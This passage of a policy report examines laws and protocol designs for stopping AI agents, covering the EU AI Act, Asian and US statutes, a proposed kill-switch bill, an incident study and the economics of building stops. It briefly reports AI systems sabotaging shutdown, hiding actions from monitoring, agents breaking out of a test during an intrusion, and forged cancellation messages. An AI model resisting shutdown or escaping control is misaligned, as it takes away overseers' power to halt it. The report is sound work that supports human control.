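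Neither duty applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Most of these rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

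The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the technical standards are not ready. A system already on the market by then falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk were still in draft in July, so companies may be unsure whether their agents are covered.

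The travel vendor's agent probably wouldn't have to comply, because the high-risk list includes recruitment but not booking trips. Suppose an employer's hiring agent asks another company's agent over A2A to rank applicants, and that agent calls a background-check tool over MCP. If the employer's overseer presses the stop button, the hiring agent has to halt, but Article 14 doesn't specify whether the ranking and the background check must halt too. The ranking agent may be a high-risk system with its own stop button, but nothing in the Act requires the employer's button to trigger it.

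The Act doesn't define a "safe state" either. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Oren Perez, lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the AI model, the connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies usually control these places, and interrupting the agent at one can leave work running at another. Perez found no law that provides for stopping an agent at several of them at once.

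Article 25(4) comes closest to connecting the companies, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. That agreement could include a duty to obey stops, but the article doesn't require one. It also exempts suppliers that publish their tools under an open-source licence, and this exemption would cover the official software kits for MCP and A2A.

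No public authority has the power to stop AI agents directly. National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but the company may get up to 15 working days to act. The Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Legal 500 notes that the power to fine these providers has applied since August 2026, so the Commission could already act against a model on which many agents depend.

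### The other laws with binding stop rules

The EU's Act is one of the seven instruments, out of forty, in which *The Law of Stop* found binding stop requirements.

| Law | Who must stop, or may order a stop | Trigger | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The overseer may interrupt the system; the deployer must suspend its use | Reason to think that use presents a risk | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
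| Korea: Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown, and the company must comply unless it has good cause | Imminent harm to life or body | Now |
| Korea: Framework Act on AI | The science minister may order a company to end a violation | An investigation that finds a breach | Since January 2026 |
| Vietnam: Law on AI | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system; state agencies may require suspension or recall | A serious incident | Since March 2026 |
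| China: Interim Measures on generative AI | The provider must stop producing illegal content; regulators may order it to suspend the service | Illegal content; refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | Since August 2023 |
| China: Measures on human-like AI services | The provider must limit or stop the service; regulators may order it to stop | A major security threat; refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | Since July 2026 |
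| California: AI Transparency Act | The provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours, and the customer must stop using the system | The customer has disabled the labelling of AI content | Since August 2026 |

Only the EU's Act, Korea's older Act and Vietnam's law are aimed at running AI systems. The other laws provide for suspending a service, ending a violation or withdrawing a licence.

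Korea's older Act has the most direct emergency power, but the minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function. An agency could therefore order a shutdown that the company has no means of carrying out. Financial harm also doesn't trigger the power, so it wouldn't cover an agent that pays the same deposit a thousand times.

Vietnam's law divides duties most completely. Developers and providers must act on a serious incident, while deployers and users must record it, report it and help fix it. Systems already running in March 2026 have a year to comply, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance, but the authorities can suspend them sooner if they pose a risk of serious harm. China's two measures mainly regulate content and consumer services, and the newer one covers AI that imitates a human companion. Neither is well suited to agents that work for businesses.

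None of the seven requires a company that stops its agent to tell the agents it has given work to.

Perez's total of forty makes such laws look slightly rarer than they are. It includes thirteen similar statutes on companion chatbots from twelve US states, and none of these statutes requires a chatbot to end a conversation. Counting them as one would give seven binding instruments out of 28. The survey also omits laws on particular activities, such as vehicle codes, some of which let regulators take an automated vehicle off the road.

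### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems in operation. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create one. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917, and the House sent it to a subcommittee on cybersecurity. In October, *The Law of Stop* still listed it as not enacted. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

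The bill covers AI systems that used more than $100 million of computing power in development. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others, for example as a hosted service, and that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

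The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring or otherwise escaping control. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed, and the department would have to check. A company that disobeyed could lose $20 million a day. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to comply in the meantime. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting.

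Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June and the intrusion at Hugging Face in July, but the bill's text may not cover either. It allows an emergency order only after an incident has happened, and in June the government acted because safeguards could be bypassed, before anyone had shown harm. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents in the July intrusion were taking a test. The government could argue that agents that have broken out of a test are no longer in one, but a bill written to address that intrusion shouldn't depend on this argument.

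In the booking example, the vendor is probably too small for the bill to cover, but the bill may cover the developer of its AI model. An order to shut down the model would keep the vendor's agent, and every other agent that relied on that model, from choosing new steps. It wouldn't recall a payment request already sent. The MCP and A2A projects would fall outside the bill because they don't sell AI systems. Their best opportunity is a clause requiring the department to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days, since those standards could recommend a common stop message.

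Other American measures focus on reporting. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, which would make developers report safety incidents. California already requires this of the largest developers, but its law doesn't let officials halt a model in response. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required a "full shutdown" capability. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that recommends controls and audits but doesn't mention stopping a system.

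### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also studied what happens in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers. Perez settled their disagreements under rules registered beforehand. Removing 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

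In 972 of these cases, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. An apology, a later patch or a lawsuit didn't count as a stop. In the other 241, companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off another 34 systems. Built-in technical controls, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped only 32.

The study found that in 340 of the incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal authority to require it or nobody had built the technical means. Which of the two was missing depended heavily on the kind of system.

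| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | No legal authority | No technical means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

For agentic systems, then, a law that only let officials order a stop would often have achieved nothing, because the system had no working means of stopping. That supports requiring a halt hook to be in place before an emergency. But 15 of the 30 agentic systems without a technical means of stopping were vehicles, and eight were robots. Only six were software agents, the kind that would use MCP or A2A, which is too few for a firm conclusion about them.

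Perez acknowledges other weaknesses. The database contains only reported incidents, so it misses many cases in which someone quietly stopped a system before it did harm. In 80% of cases the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, and in 60% they agreed on whether a stop was feasible. They were even less reliable at judging how autonomous a system was, and the table above depends on those judgments. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which both models had agreed, five needed correcting.

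The finding that legal authority was usually missing also depends partly on a classification rule. The study counted harms from AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps by default. Perez calculates that if the disputed cases settled by this rule were counted as technical, the legal share of the 632 cases would fall from 80% to 68%. The rule's influence was wider than that, because both models cited it in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Counting all 249 as technical, an extreme assumption, would cut the legal share to about 41%. This objection is weaker against the result for agentic systems, because the rule could only have added legal gaps.

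### The duties that Perez proposes

*The Law of Stop* recommends requiring whoever controls each of the six places to maintain a means of stopping agents there and to use it when ordered. To avert serious and imminent harm, an agency could order cloud providers, model hosts and gateways to interrupt specified agent activity. Each order would include reasons and conditions for restarting, and would expire after a short period unless the agency renewed it. Affected companies could get a prompt review.

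Every company that must cooperate in a stop would also have to accept an interruption plan before deployment. This is workable for a bank and its cloud provider, which already have a long contract. It is much harder under A2A, where an agent can find a new partner in the middle of a job by reading the partner's agent card. The companies can't negotiate a plan in seconds, so the plan would have to consist of standard terms that every agent accepts in advance. A stop rule in the protocol could supply those terms.

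Perez would also give more people access to the evidence that justifies a stop. Deployers could see the provider's test records, and outside evaluators would have a legal right to inspect models. Under the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform first the provider and then the authorities, but Perez wants the deployer to inform both at the same time.

Other proposals are meant for cases where a stop fails. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep a minimum service running without the AI system, and equipment that an agent controls would need a manual stop that anyone present could use. The law could also require a delay before certain actions become irreversible, such as holding a transfer before it settles. A one-hour hold on the hotel deposit might help the user more than a faster cancellation message, because the user could still recover the money if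 the vendor failed to respond. A delay could do harm when a payment is urgent, so Perez would allow exceptions.

### Four ways to make a voluntary specification compulsory

Perez's duties would need new legislation. Existing law already has several ways of giving force to a document that somebody else has written.

The AI Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed under Article 40 to meet the requirements the standard covers. A provider need not follow the standard, but must then demonstrate compliance another way. Companies value this certainty enough that the lack of standards helped to delay the Act. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of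 high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, wanted "standards, specifications and guidelines" in place before the duties began.

A standard for Article 14 could require a high-risk agent to forward a stop to any agent it has given work to, and could name an MCP or A2A extension as one way to do this. CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt that text themselves, because the protocol projects aren't European standards bodies.

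A regulator can also name a specification in a binding rule, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. US health regulators did this with FHIR, a standard that the non-profit HL7 wrote for exchanging medical records. A 2020 rule required developers of certified health-record software to support version 4.0.1, but placed no duty on HL7. A financial regulator could likewise require payment companies to support a stop extension before they accept charges from agents.

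US federal rules can incorporate only a fixed edition of a standard, so later versions don't count until the agency acts. Two MCP releases are planned each year, so a rule that named the March 2027 version would be two releases behind by the end of March 2028. The health regulators eased this problem by letting developers move voluntarily to newer versions that the regulators had approved. Federal policy also favours standards from bodies with open, balanced decision-making and a right of appeal. The vetoes of MCP's two Lead Maintainers could count against MCP, although agencies may use standards from bodies that don't meet these criteria.

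Public procurement can move faster than legislation because a government buyer needs only a contract. It can also reach further down a delegation chain than most statutes, since the buyer can require its supplier to pass the same terms to subcontractors. US federal contractors must already pass down basic rules for protecting government information on their computers, but those rules exempt off-the-shelf products. A clause requiring agents to stop would miss many ready-made agents if it had the same exemption.

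Negligence law works after the harm has happened. A court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard can be evidence of what that involves even if no law makes the standard mandatory. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that published reports of agents exceeding their instructions have made this kind of harm foreseeable. On that view, no responsible director could authorise such an agent without limiting its authority and having a way to revoke it. The paper also cites a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a travel vendor that blamed its agent couldn't expect a better result.

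The vendor also could not defend itself by showing that most other vendors' agents stop just as unreliably. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tug owner liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind what care requires. If a tested stop extension were published for MCP and A2A, a claimant could argue that a vendor who left it out had likewise failed to take reasonable care.

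The argument would be stronger for an injury than for a lost deposit. US courts usually reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss, so the user would normally have to rely on the contract with the vendor. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, also doesn't compensate for a lost payment alone, only for injury, damaged property and lost data. Under the directive, a court can presume that a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage, so a binding stop rule would also make it easier for victims to win compensation.

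Someone could conceivably sue the protocol project itself. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court upheld a negligence verdict against the American Association of Blood Banks, a private body that set standards for its members. A patient had caught HIV from a transfusion after the association declined to recommend an available screening test. Other courts have ruled that standards bodies owed no duty to the people their standards affected. The association also had far more influence over blood banks than MCP's maintainers have over the companies that use their protocol, so a similar claim against the maintainers would be difficult.

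| Route | Protocol project | Operator of a tool server or remote agent | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Not bound | Bound in effect if it provides a high-risk system; otherwise only by contract | Affected through the system it buys; has its own duties to oversee and suspend |
| Incorporation by reference | Not bound, unless the rule names it | Bound if the rule covers its industry | Bound if the rule covers its industry |
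| Public procurement | Not bound | Bound as a supplier, or as a subcontractor if the terms pass down | Bound if it is the contractor; a public body can bind itself by policy |
| Negligence | Liability possible but unlikely | May be liable | May be liable |

All four routes put most of the pressure on companies that run or use agents. If enough of those companies needed a stop extension to satisfy regulators, customers or courts, they would have reason to ask the protocol projects for one.

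### Too early, too heavy, or in conflict?

A law might freeze a bad design. A regulation based on MCP's November 2025 rules for long jobs, for example, would have required a way of reporting cancellations that the maintainers soon dropped. Lawmakers could avoid this by regulating the result and leaving the message format to engineers. They could, for instance, ban new payments after a deadline and require an accurate report. But if every company met that duty in its own way, a stop could still fail wherever work passed from one company to another. A regulator could therefore begin with the result and name a particular extension only after independent implementations of it had worked together, which is the test MCP already uses for a stable extension.

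Another objection is that regulation could impose legal duties on volunteers. Someone who maintains a software kit in the evenings can't take responsibility for every company that installs it, and might quit if the law required it. This is a good reason not to penalise the projects, but a weaker reason to exempt them altogether, since many of the people who control MCP and A2A work for large technology companies. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act treats organisations that support open-source software for commercial use as "stewards", which must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities but don't face fines. Similarly, a stop law could require the Linux Foundation to publish known faults in its projects' stop functions, and reserve fines for companies that deploy agents.

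Conflicting national orders are harder to handle. One government might order a payment provider to refuse an agent's charges while another ordered it to keep serving the same customers. Courts have already disagreed about how far such orders should reach. Perez contrasts a Canadian ruling that made Google remove search results worldwide with an EU ruling that declined to require this. Companies could use a common stop message without accepting a common authority, because each operator could keep its own list of the officials it has to obey. The operator would still need to know which country's law covers a job. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in June, and a request that has passed through three agents may reveal even less about the person who started it.

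An international agreement could settle some of these conflicts in advance. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments could use such talks to decide whose stop order takes priority when several claim authority over one job, and whom a company should contact to verify an order. The compact would probably not bind companies until their own countries put it into law.

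## What incentives work against a mandatory stop?

A company that builds a reliable stop into its agent pays for all of it, but most of the benefit may go to its customers and to people it has never dealt with. In public, the people who write MCP and A2A give other reasons for caution, namely that extra rules burden implementers and that strangers mustn't be able to cancel someone else's work. Worries about lost fees and lawsuits are harder to document and are mostly inferred from how vendors make money.

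### Easy protocols spread faster

A protocol becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, so its maintainers want it to be easy to implement. The first design principle in the Model Context Protocol architecture document is "Servers should be extremely easy to build". The protocol's *Design Principles*, which Core Maintainers cite when they accept or reject proposals, describes every addition as a permanent commitment and "a cost for client implementers to support". The maintainers will consider a "good enough" design if a more correct one would create friction.

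They also favour features that "degrade gracefully" over those that work only when every participant is equally capable. A stop rule fits this principle poorly, because a stop that must pass through three companies works fully only if all three support it. An author can still propose a rule that conflicts with a principle, but should acknowledge the conflict and argue for the rule.

TinyFish's *Why 16000 MCP Servers Appeared* attributes MCP's growth to its lack of approval processes, vendor certification and a gatekeeping registry. This is one software vendor's inference, and support from popular assistants such as ChatGPT must also have attracted developers.

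Some software can't easily support cancellation. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, keeps cancellation optional because, according to its documentation, a program that does only one thing at a time may be unable to react to the message. Other developers just haven't added cancellation yet. In January 2026, nine months after Google launched A2A, every attempt to cancel a running task with CancelTask in Google's own Agent Development Kit failed with a "not implemented" error (ryleymao, 2026). A fix that ryleymao submitted on GitHub was still awaiting review late that month. This suggests that cancellation was a low priority for Google, not that Google opposed it.

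The maintainers do accept rules that make systems slower or less convenient when they see a need. The Agentic AI Foundation praised the removal of task listing from MCP as "choosing a safer design over a convenient one". Chang and McCaffrey also made servers wait until a new task is safely stored before returning its ID. They acknowledged that this would slow some systems down, but without it a client would have no way to check whether its task had been lost. They allowed a looser rule for cancellation because, in their view, what the client does next doesn't depend on the result. In the booking example it does depend on the result, because the user has to know whether to seek a refund. A proposal for a stricter rule should therefore start with cases like that one.

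Waiting also makes the change harder, because somebody would have to update every new server built on the current rules. The Model Context Protocol maintainers counted 97 million downloads a month in December 2025, and the figure reached almost half a billion in 2026.

### Vendors earn money by finishing work

A vendor that charges for each completed booking loses a fee whenever it honours a cancellation. One that charges by running time earns more the longer its agent runs. Vendors also promise their customers reliable service, which a stop ordered by an outsider could interrupt.

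Chang and McCaffrey gave a technical reason for letting the server decide whether to stop. The rule also suits a vendor that would rather finish paid work, but that commercial motive is an inference.

Contracts can cover much of a vendor's losses from a stop. Hotels already sell cancellable rooms, often at a higher price, and an agent vendor could similarly charge for work already done plus a cancellation fee. If a stop order covers only one customer's job, other customers lose nothing. Emergency stops are a harder case because a vendor might lose a day's revenue over a fault in someone else's agent.

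### A stronger stop is more tempting to forge

A2A agents can currently decline a cancellation, which limits what an attacker gains by forging one. If agents had to obey, an attacker could reliably interrupt a competitor's work by forging a cancellation.

TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, offers a precedent. It has a reset message that ends a connection immediately, but no strong check on who sent it. In 2007 researchers and journalists caught the internet provider Comcast forging these messages to interrupt its customers' file sharing.

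Chang and McCaffrey raise a similar concern about MCP. If a server can't tell who owns a task, anyone who has the task's ID can cancel it, so the extension requires IDs that outsiders can't guess.

The signed order in the sample clause would be safer than a secret ID, because the agents and gateways that handle a job see its ID but couldn't forge the signature.

### A duty to stop is a promise that vendors can break

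Under the sample clause, a customer whose deposit went through after the deadline could use the vendor's own signed report as evidence of a breach. A vendor's lawyers might reasonably prefer to promise best efforts and sign no reports. This is again an inference, since neither MCP's design principles nor Chang and McCaffrey's reasoning mentions liability.

A vendor can already be liable under its contract or for negligence, so leaving out a mandatory stop doesn't remove the legal risk. A precise rule could even protect a careful vendor by letting it show that it had met the deadline.

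Getting vendors to report faults honestly is harder, because an honest report could cost them money. US aviation has a partial solution. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. A stop law could similarly reduce fines for faults that a vendor reports, while still letting customers recover their losses.

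### Foreign customers distrust a switch held abroad

A company in Brazil or Germany may not want to depend on agents that the US government can switch off. The June order against Anthropic's models cut off users worldwide, and *The Law of Stop* notes that the US government neither published the order nor stated its legal basis.

A supplier can lose customers even over a disputed incident. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to a Microsoft email account after US sanctions. Microsoft denied cutting off its services to the court, which later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

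But keeping a stop message out of MCP and A2A wouldn't protect these customers. In June the government acted through the models' developer, without needing a protocol message. Customers would gain more control from a rule that gives the stop key to whoever started the job. A Brazilian company could then stop its own booking without giving any official the same power.

### Anyone can remove the rule from open-source code

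Developers who dislike a stop rule can copy the protocol's code, delete the rule and publish the result as a separate project, called a fork. Large companies can fork a project quickly. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a widely used database, tightened its licence. About a week later the Linux Foundation launched a fork called Valkey, with support from AWS, Google and Oracle.

But those companies wanted to keep offering a database that their customers already used. A fork of MCP that only removed the stop would offer customers nothing new, and its agents would still need to work with everyone else's. If payment providers refused charges from agents without the stop extension, a vendor that used the fork would lose access to those providers. A vendor that only wanted to avoid stopping its agents could also ignore the rule privately, which would be easier than running a fork. The threat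 of a fork may therefore matter most in negotiations, where maintainers might weaken a rule to keep a large company from leaving.

### Why a worthwhile stop may not get built

A vendor that considers only its own costs and benefits will build a stop if:

> yearly cost < probability of an incident × loss × share of the loss that the vendor bears

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an incident that causes a $50 million loss, and a stop would prevent all of it. The vendor would bear 10% of the loss, and its customers and others would bear the rest. All these figures are illustrative.

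The stop would save a total of $500,000 a year on average, but only $50,000 of that would go to the vendor. If the stop costs $200,000 a year, it is worth having overall, but the vendor would lose $150,000 a year by building it. The vendor would save money only if it bore more than 40% of the losses that the stop prevents.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Yearly benefit to everyone | Yearly benefit to the vendor | Yearly cost | Worth having? | Does the vendor build it? |
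|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $500,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | Yes | No |
| The vendor bears half the loss | $500,000 | $250,000 | $200,000 | Yes | Yes |
| An official software kit does most of the work | $500,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | Yes | Yes |
| The stop works only half the time because suppliers may ignore it | $250,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 | Yes | No |
| False stops add $350,000 in costs | $500,000 | $50,000 | $550,000 | No | No |

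In the fourth case, vendors have a reason to wait for one another, because a stop is worth less to the first company that builds one than to the last. A mandatory rule would remove that reason. In the fifth, opponents can be right on economic grounds, because a stop that often interrupts legitimate work may cost more than it saves.

The vendor's actual share of a loss could differ from the share set by law or its contracts. It would be higher if customers left after an incident. But a small vendor can't pay more than it owns, so one with $2 million in assets would bear at most 4% of a $50 million loss.

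### Would agreeing on a stop break antitrust law?

Vendors could avoid waiting for one another by agreeing to build a stop together, but many of them are competitors, and antitrust law limits what competitors may agree. US courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, meaning no justification can make them legal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", asking whether an agreement harms competition more than it helps.

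Technical standards normally get this more lenient treatment. OpenJurist's *15 USC 4302* guarantees it to standards development organisations while they are developing standards, but not to the companies that take part. To qualify, an organisation needs open and balanced procedures with a right of appeal. MCP might not qualify, because its Lead Maintainers have vetoes, but it would still benefit from the courts' general tolerance of standards work. *Laws, Cases and Regulations* quotes a federal appeals court's view that a trade association is not by nature a "walking conspiracy".

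Companies can lose that tolerance by abusing the process. Quimbee's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* describes how makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a standards meeting with 230 new members, who voted down a rival plastic product. In 1988 the US Supreme Court upheld a damages award against the largest of those makers. Vendors would take a similar risk if they packed a vote to defeat a stop rule, or wrote a stop rule that only their own products could meet.

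Agreeing to shut out agents that can't stop would be riskier than agreeing on the standard. If AWS, Google and Microsoft jointly refused to host such agents, an excluded vendor could call it a boycott. The protocol projects could more safely publish a test and let each cloud provider decide separately whether to require it.

On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). Six days before the suit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed. The subscribers say slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on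 its own, but they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

That argument has some precedent. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price because it thought cheap engineering endangered the public. A stop rule should be easier to defend than a slowdown, because it doesn't limit what companies develop, when they release it or what they charge. It would still help for supporters to explain how the rule promotes competition, for example by making customers more willing to try an unfamiliar vendor.

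*AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) reports experts' views on whether companies need special protection to coordinate a slowdown for safety reasons. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from regulators. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could address safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

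Officials have taken a similar position. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any AI lab with a concern. The article treats technical standards as legally riskier than sharing information about security flaws, and warns that private plaintiffs may sue even if regulators don't object.

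Companies also have less written guidance than they used to. In 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in 2026 they consulted on replacements. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, wants them to confirm that open, non-discriminatory work on safety standards will be judged under the rule of reason. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) asks them to protect the sharing of aggregated or anonymised data, which could help vendors compare how often their stops fail.

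*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. The protocol projects could reduce that risk by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Private parties could still sue, but antitrust concerns are a better reason to write a stop rule openly than to avoid writing one.

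### How phone makers came to accept a kill switch

The smartphone industry also resisted a kill switch, but made it a standard feature within about two years. *Consumer Reports* estimated that thieves took phones from 3.1 million Americans in 2013. Prosecutors in New York and San Francisco wanted owners to be able to disable stolen phones remotely, so that the phones would be hard to sell.

CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, objected that hackers could use a phone kill switch against officials and emergency services, and that owners might be unable to use recovered phones again. San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, also suspected a commercial motive. He said that mobile carriers had rejected a kill switch that Samsung wanted to preinstall, and that emails suggested the carriers feared losing income from phone insurance.

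In April 2014, the main phone manufacturers and carriers promised to offer a free antitheft tool on new phones from July 2015. Minnesota passed a law requiring such a tool the next month. California's Senate had narrowly rejected a stronger bill in April, but Apple and Microsoft dropped their opposition after amendments that included a later deadline. The amended bill passed in August and required phones to prompt their owners to turn on the antitheft tool during setup.

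California's law also dealt with the main objections. It required that owners be able to unlock a recovered phone, and government agencies generally needed a court order before using the lock to cut off service. Manufacturers built the lock into phones sold nationwide instead of making separate models for two states. Apple introduced its lock in September 2013 and turned it on by default a year later.

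The effect on theft is less clear. The prosecutors reported that in the year after Apple introduced its lock, iPhone thefts fell by 25% in New York and 40% in San Francisco. But the prosecutors had campaigned for the lock, and theft might have fallen without it. An earlier comparison is more persuasive. Over six months, robberies of iPhones in San Francisco fell by 38%, while robberies of Samsung phones, which didn't yet have a similar lock, rose by 12%. Some thieves may have switched brands, though, in which case the lock moved some robberies to Samsung phones rather than preventing them. Phone theft in London later rose sharply even though almost every phone had a lock, partly because gangs could send stolen phones abroad or sell them for parts.

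The precedent suggests that companies can change their minds quickly once a large market sets a deadline and one manufacturer shows that the feature works. Agents are a harder case, because a phone has one owner, who chose it and benefits from the lock, and a few companies make most of the phones. An agent may work for a customer several companies away, who didn't choose it and may not know it exists.

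### What pushes the other way

Large buyers can make vendors bear more of the loss. Rao Surapaneni, a vice-president at Google Cloud, told Axios that A2A's creators expected customers to use agents from several suppliers. A bank that does this has good reason to want one way to stop them all. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* advises companies to consider mechanisms for suspending autonomous functions and to review their contracts with AI developers. The vendor in the illustrative example would build the stop if a contract made it responsible for half the loss.

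Insurers can also set conditions for coverage. After heavy losses from ransomware, many cyber insurers refused to cover companies that didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Insurers could ask agent vendors for a recent stop test. But an insurer that covers only the vendor's liability would save $50,000 a year in the example, so it wouldn't offer a discount large enough to pay for a $200,000 stop. Insurers that cover the customers' losses have more to gain, and they could ask customers to use only vendors that pass the test.

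Serious incidents change what companies and regulators expect. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC opened an investigation into several leading AI companies after a series of security breaches by autonomous AI. The voluntary White House accord of September has no formal means of enforcement, so it puts less pressure on the companies than the investigation does.

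Incidents also help developers who already want better controls. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) cites the July intrusion at Hugging Face to show what can happen when an agent's authority isn't limited to a particular task. It points out that A2A lets an agent ask for authorisation but doesn't define how to revoke it. AGNTCY is promoting its own identity system, but it is right about A2A's specification.

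*Capability Negotiation for A2A* (kurt-r2c, 2025) proposes giving agents only the authority they need for a task. In the GitHub discussion of the proposal, a participant described a draft specification that covers passing revocations along a chain. The participant was looking for partners to turn the draft into an open standard, so that developers wouldn't all "reinvent the wheel".

Vendors also need to recall their own agents. OpenAI took six days to find the last copy of a model it had decided to shut down, and a travel vendor with a faulty booking agent could lose money on duplicate deposits until it found every copy. To recall an agent quickly, the vendor needs an up-to-date list of running tasks, a record of the tools and outside agents each task has started, and a way to halt them. Once it has these, letting customers stop their own jobs would mainly require adding a signature check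 and a report, which would cost much less than building a stop from scratch.
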